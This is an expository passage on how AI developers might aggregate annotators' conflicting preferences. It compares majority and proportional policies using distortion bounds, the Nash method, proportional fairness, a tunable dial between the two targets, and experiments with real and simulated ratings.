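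The proportional policy never gives the highest total, because its result is an average of the results for the two fixed answers. The majority's response is best if each member of the smaller group cares less than 1.5 times as much as each member of the larger one, and the minority's is best if they care more than that. The proportional policy protects a developer who doesn't know which case applies. Here it always yields at least 40% of the best possible total, while the majority policy could yield almost none of it. But choosing between the two responses by coin toss guarantees 50%, so a developer who wanted only this protection would ignore the groups' shares. Matching the shares therefore needs another justification, such as fairness.

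### What comparisons reveal about intensity

A recorded choice shows which response someone preferred but not how much they cared. Many choices together show a little more, because people who barely care choose less consistently. If the chance of choosing a response rose linearly with its benefit, the developer could estimate total benefit by counting votes. Halpern and colleagues point out that no other relationship allows this, even with only two responses.

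Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, work out how much benefit this can cost. They assume that a person's benefit u from any response lies between 0 and 1, and that the person chooses y over z with probability

σ(η · (u(y) − u(z)))

where σ is the logistic function and η measures how reliably people choose what benefits them more. (The paper writes β for η, which is unrelated to the penalty for leaving the reference model.) At η = 1, people choose the better response only 73% of the time even when the difference is as large as it can be. At η = 10, a difference of 0.3 is enough for 95%. As η grows, choices become more reliable but reveal less about how much anyone cares.

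Suppose η = 10, and 19 people gain 1 from response x and nothing from response y, while 81 people gain 0.05 from y and nothing from x. The 19 choose x almost every time, and the 81 choose y about 62% of the time, so y gets 50.4% of all choices. A majority policy therefore always gives y, for a total benefit of about 4, although x would produce 19. The first group's gain is 20 times as large as the second's, but it moves their choices only about four times as far from 50–50, because choice rates are capped at 100%.

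The *distortion* of a method is the highest average benefit that any policy could give, divided by the average benefit of the policy that the method produces, for whichever population makes this ratio largest. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 5 means that the method can lose four fifths of the possible benefit. Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person makes one comparison and there are many responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

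(η/2) · (1 + exp(−η)) / (1 − exp(−η))

The proof constructs a population in which every pairwise vote is a tie. One response greatly benefits a small minority, but the comparisons don't show which one.

The Nash method, which targets the maximal lottery, meets this limit exactly. Standard training with no penalty for diverging from the reference model picks the Borda winner, whose distortion is at most the square of the limit.

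| η | Nash method | Standard training, upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.00 |

The true figure for standard training may be lower than its upper bound, but for large η it is at least about η, which is twice the Nash method's figure.

The proof for the Nash method is short. Let ℓ = (σ(η) − ½)/η. For benefits between 0 and 1,

σ(η · (u(y) − u(z))) − ½ ≤ η · (u(y)/4 − ℓ · u(z))

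If we draw y from the Nash policy and z from the policy with the highest average benefit, the left side is zero or more on average, because the Nash policy wins at least half of its comparisons against any other policy. The right side is therefore also zero or more on average, so the Nash policy's average benefit is at least 4ℓ times the best policy's, and 1/(4ℓ) equals the limit above.

This is the strongest welfare argument for the majority policy, because the Nash method always gives the Condorcet winner when one exists. However, the lower limit depends on having many responses. In the example with 19 and 81 people, a policy that gave x and y in proportion to their recorded votes would produce a total of about 11.5 instead of 4.

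Standard training can do much worse if the policy has to stay close to the reference model. Suppose most comparisons involve a popular response, c, that the reference model almost never gives. A large majority gains a little from a and nothing from b, while a tiny minority gains a lot from b. Standard training scores a and b mainly by how often they beat c, and b can score higher because its few supporters choose it so reliably. The policy can't give c much more often than the reference model does, so it mostly gives b, although a benefits people far more in total. The loss here grows exponentially with η. Gölz and colleagues leave open whether it can be as large when the compared responses come from the reference model itself. The Nash method's guarantee still holds, relative to the best policy that stays equally close to the reference model.

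These bounds describe the population that is worst for each method, so they do not predict what a developer will lose in practice. They also assume that everyone has the same η. If some annotators are careless, their inconsistent choices will look like weak preferences.

### Losses with real ratings

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, measured losses using 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They gave each training method one simulated comparison per person but not the ratings, then used other people's ratings to calculate how much each group benefited. In the main test, simulated people always chose the coffee they had rated higher, a case in which η is infinite and the theory sets no limit on losses.

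The actual losses were small. For the worst-served of six overlapping groups, the Nash method's distortion averaged 1.28, meaning the best fixed mix for that group would have given it 28% more benefit. A policy that could serve each group a different mix had a worst-group distortion of 1.08, and serving all four coffees equally often, with no training, had one of 1.12. Compared with the equal mix, the Nash method raised the population's average benefit but lowered the benefit of several groups.

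Brodkey and colleagues then had a language model play people of different ages and backgrounds and rate six answers to the question of why the sky is blue. The worst-group distortion was 1.36 for the Nash method and 1.07 for the policy that could adapt to groups. The equal mix had added little distortion when people differed in taste, but here its distortion was much higher, at 1.74, partly because two of the six answers were factually wrong.

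Both tests kept every policy fairly close to the equal mix, which limited how bad any policy could be, and neither test included a policy based on first-choice shares. Still, the results suggest that adapting answers to groups can matter more than which single rule is used.

### Rules that use complete rankings

Majority rule looks worse in the older literature on distortion, which assumes that voters submit complete rankings without noise. Gölz and colleagues note that in this setting the Borda count and every Condorcet-consistent rule have infinite distortion, because they can select an answer that benefits nobody. If annotators value only their first choice, this happens with D, the bland fourth answer on car-free streets, which everyone ranks second and all these rules select. The proportional policy would satisfy 36.5 annotators on average, and always answering A would satisfy 45.

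But suppose everyone likes D nearly as much as their favourite and gets nothing from the other answers. Always answering D then produces about 2.7 times as much benefit as the proportional policy. The gap widens with more groups. If 100 equal groups have different favourites but share a second choice they like nearly as much, always giving the shared choice produces about 100 times as much benefit as random dictatorship.

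A rule can do better by looking further down the rankings. In *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting*, Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues (2022) designed a rule whose distortion grows in proportion to √m when each person's benefits add up to 1, where m is the number of alternatives. No rule's distortion can grow more slowly, and the best possible rate for rules that always name a single winner is m². Their rule uses small committees chosen so that as many voters as possible rank at least one member highly. Representing large groups helps raise total benefit because an ignored group might be the one that cared most.

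Ebadian and colleagues also study a standard called *proportional fairness*. Write u_i(π) for person i's average benefit from policy π. The policy is proportionally fair if, for every response y,

average over people of u_i(y) / u_i(π) ≤ 1

Switching to y may help some people, but their gains relative to what they have now cannot outweigh other people's losses.

Either target can meet this standard on the original car-free question, depending on how much people value their second choice. Suppose everyone values their first choice at 1, their second at v and their last at 0. If v is at least 0.45, always answering B is proportionally fair. If v is 0, the fair policy is the proportional one, which answers A 45% of the time, B 20% and C 35%.

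Rankings don't reveal v, but Ebadian and colleagues prove that some rule always comes within a factor on the order of log m of proportional fairness. They compare rules by a related standard, the *core*, under which no group can use its proportional share of the outcome to make some members better off and none worse off. Their rule also comes within a factor of about log m of the core. Random dictatorship may miss it by a factor of m, because it gives each group its share of first choices but ignores any second choice the members have in common.

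A rule that gives annotators no incentive to misreport their preferences can only be so fair. For any such strategy-proof rule, the factor for proportional fairness, where lower is fairer, must grow at least as fast as √m. These rules also require complete rankings, which annotators rarely provide.

### A dial between the two targets

No rule can meet both targets, because even with two responses, the majority target requires always giving the majority's favourite, while the proportional target requires sometimes giving the minority's. Kim and colleagues therefore propose an adjustable setting between the two.

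Their policy for unlabelled comparisons gives each response a probability in proportion to u_i, its worst pairwise result, and they sharpen it with a parameter, here called s:

π(i) = u_i · exp(s · u_i) / (sum over j of u_j · exp(s · u_j))

At s = 0 this is the original policy. As s grows, it approaches a policy that always gives the response whose worst result is better than the others' worst results. That response is the Condorcet winner if one exists. The table shows the effect on the car-free question. The win rate is against a response drawn uniformly at random from the three, and a tie counts as half a win.

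| s | A | B | C | Worst-served group's fraction of its share | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 41% | 26% | 74% | 50.7% |
| 10 | 22% | 72% | 6% | 18% | 53.9% |
| 50 | 1% | 99% | 0% | under 0.1% | 56.6% |

The same setting has very different effects on close and lopsided questions. With two responses and s = 10, the policy gives the more popular one 56% of the time when opinion splits 51–49, 92% when it splits 60–40, and more than 99.9% when it splits 80–20. It avoids a sudden reversal near a tie, but it almost never gives the response preferred by a 20% minority, the kind of group most likely to lose on every question.

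Kim and colleagues tested different values of s on their film rankings. As s rose, the win rate against a randomly chosen film increased from 0.599 to 0.778, while the fraction of its share that the worst-served group received fell from 0.487 to 0. The fraction at s = 0 was above the guaranteed minimum of about 0.26. Standard training had a win rate of 0.778 and the Nash method 0.771, and both left at least one group with nothing. Standard training has an advantage on win rate because a film's win rate against random rivals is essentially its Borda score.

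The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on two datasets. The first had ten questions about favourite colours, with 1,000 simulated annotators. The second was Alpaca-GPT4, a collection of 52,000 prompts, for which GPT-4.1 simulated two groups making up 80% and 20% of annotators. In one test, one group wanted simple answers and the other wanted expert answers. In another test, one group wanted friendly answers and the other wanted unfriendly ones. Here the win rate is against the model before fine-tuning, and "share" means the fraction of its share that the worst-served group received.

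| | s = 0 | s = 1 | Direct preference optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours: win rate | 0.616 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| Colours: share | 0.088 | 0.0003 | 0.0000 |
| Expertise: win rate | 0.761 | 0.764 | 0.770 |
| Expertise: share | 0.143 | 0.127 | 0.132 |
| Style: win rate | 0.840 | 0.853 | 0.848 |
| Style: share | 0.501 | 0.364 | 0.379 |

The trade-off is clear for colours but weak for the Alpaca prompts, where varying s hardly changed the win rate. Kim and colleagues attribute this mainly to errors by GPT-4.1, which also judged which group each new answer suited. More worryingly, the policy was far from proportional even at s = 0. When there are only two kinds of answer, the formula should match the shares exactly, yet one group got only 14% of its share in the expertise test and 50% in the style test. Either the training did not reach its target or the measurements were badly off, so the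 guarantees do not yet extend to a trained language model.

### Training on real disagreement

The experiments with Qwen used simulated annotators. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues instead collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. The participants judged 1,761 responses to gender-related prompts for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. About three people rated each response, and they disagreed roughly 85% of the time.

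Ali and colleagues then used direct preference optimisation to train seven models on the toxicity ratings, changing only how they handled the disagreement. GPT-4o-mini scored the results.

| Ratings used for training | Average change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating for each response | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One person's rating for each response | −0.146 |
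| Only ratings on which everyone agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than a majority vote did. The amount of data may explain some of this difference, since keeping every rating supplies about three labels per response, and requiring full agreement discards most responses. But averaging leaves one label per response, as a majority vote does, and it reduced toxicity almost as much as keeping every rating. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from recording how strongly people object, which a majority vote discards.

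The choice of annotators had smaller effects than the way their ratings were combined. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher for emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives' ratings, and those trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants' ratings. Training on women's ratings instead of men's lowered toxicity by 0.035, while training on every rating instead of a majority vote lowered it by 0.084.

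These results support keeping annotators' disagreement in the data, whether the developer then chooses a majority or a proportional policy. They do not show that proportional aggregation is better, because the study did not test it. The researchers chose lower toxicity as a goal, and a model could achieve it while moving further from what some participants wanted. The models also answered with no randomness, so each gave one response per prompt, whichever ratings it had learned from.

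### Which compromises people endorse

Another way to compare the targets is to ask people which outcomes they consider fair. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, asked participants to choose the "best compromise" among three health proposals affecting three groups of equal size. In one case, the proposals reduced the cost of a medical visit by these amounts:

| Proposal | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Product |
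|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | $51 | $1 | $1 | 53 | 51 |
| Two | $1 | $101 | $101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Three | $51 | $51 | $51 | 153 | 132,651 |

Adding up the benefits favours proposal two, while multiplying them favours proposal three, because one very small benefit greatly lowers the product. When the two methods disagreed, participants strongly preferred the proposal with the higher product. Moore and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which participants preferred a higher total to the best outcome for the least advantaged person, so this result doesn't mean that people care only about the worst-off group.

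Applied to a model that answers repeatedly, the product can favour the proportional policy. With a 60–40 split and no compromise available, let x be the rate at which the model gives the majority's response. If people benefit only from their preferred response, the product of everyone's average benefit is proportional to

x^60 · (1 − x)^40

which is highest at x = 0.6. The answer stays the same if each of the 40 cares five times as much, because this multiplies the product by the same amount for every x. When a good compromise exists, the product favours the compromise instead. On the car-free question it is highest when the model always answers B, provided that people value their second choice at 0.45 or more. In fact, the policy with the highest product is always the proportionally fair one.

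That extends the participants' judgements, which concerned fixed proposals with known benefits. Moore and colleagues did not ask about lotteries, AI responses or groups of different sizes, so their results don't show whether people would accept an answer drawn at random, or think that a larger group should get its way more often. The words "best compromise" may also have encouraged participants to look for an equal division.

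### Effects on regular users

These studies scored single responses, calculated benefits from existing ratings or asked about hypothetical proposals. None followed users over time. A regular user might value the variety of a proportional policy, or lose trust in a model that supports car-free streets on Monday and opposes them on Thursday. Under a majority policy, people in a minority might stop using a model that never gives their view, and people in the majority might come to think everyone agrees with them.

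A developer could test which target serves people better by randomly assigning regular users, for several months, to a model with a majority policy, one with a proportional policy or one that describes several views in its replies. Surveys could then measure how useful people found the answers and how accurately they could estimate the spread of public opinion, with separate results for those whose views were usually in the minority. The developer could also record who stopped using the model.
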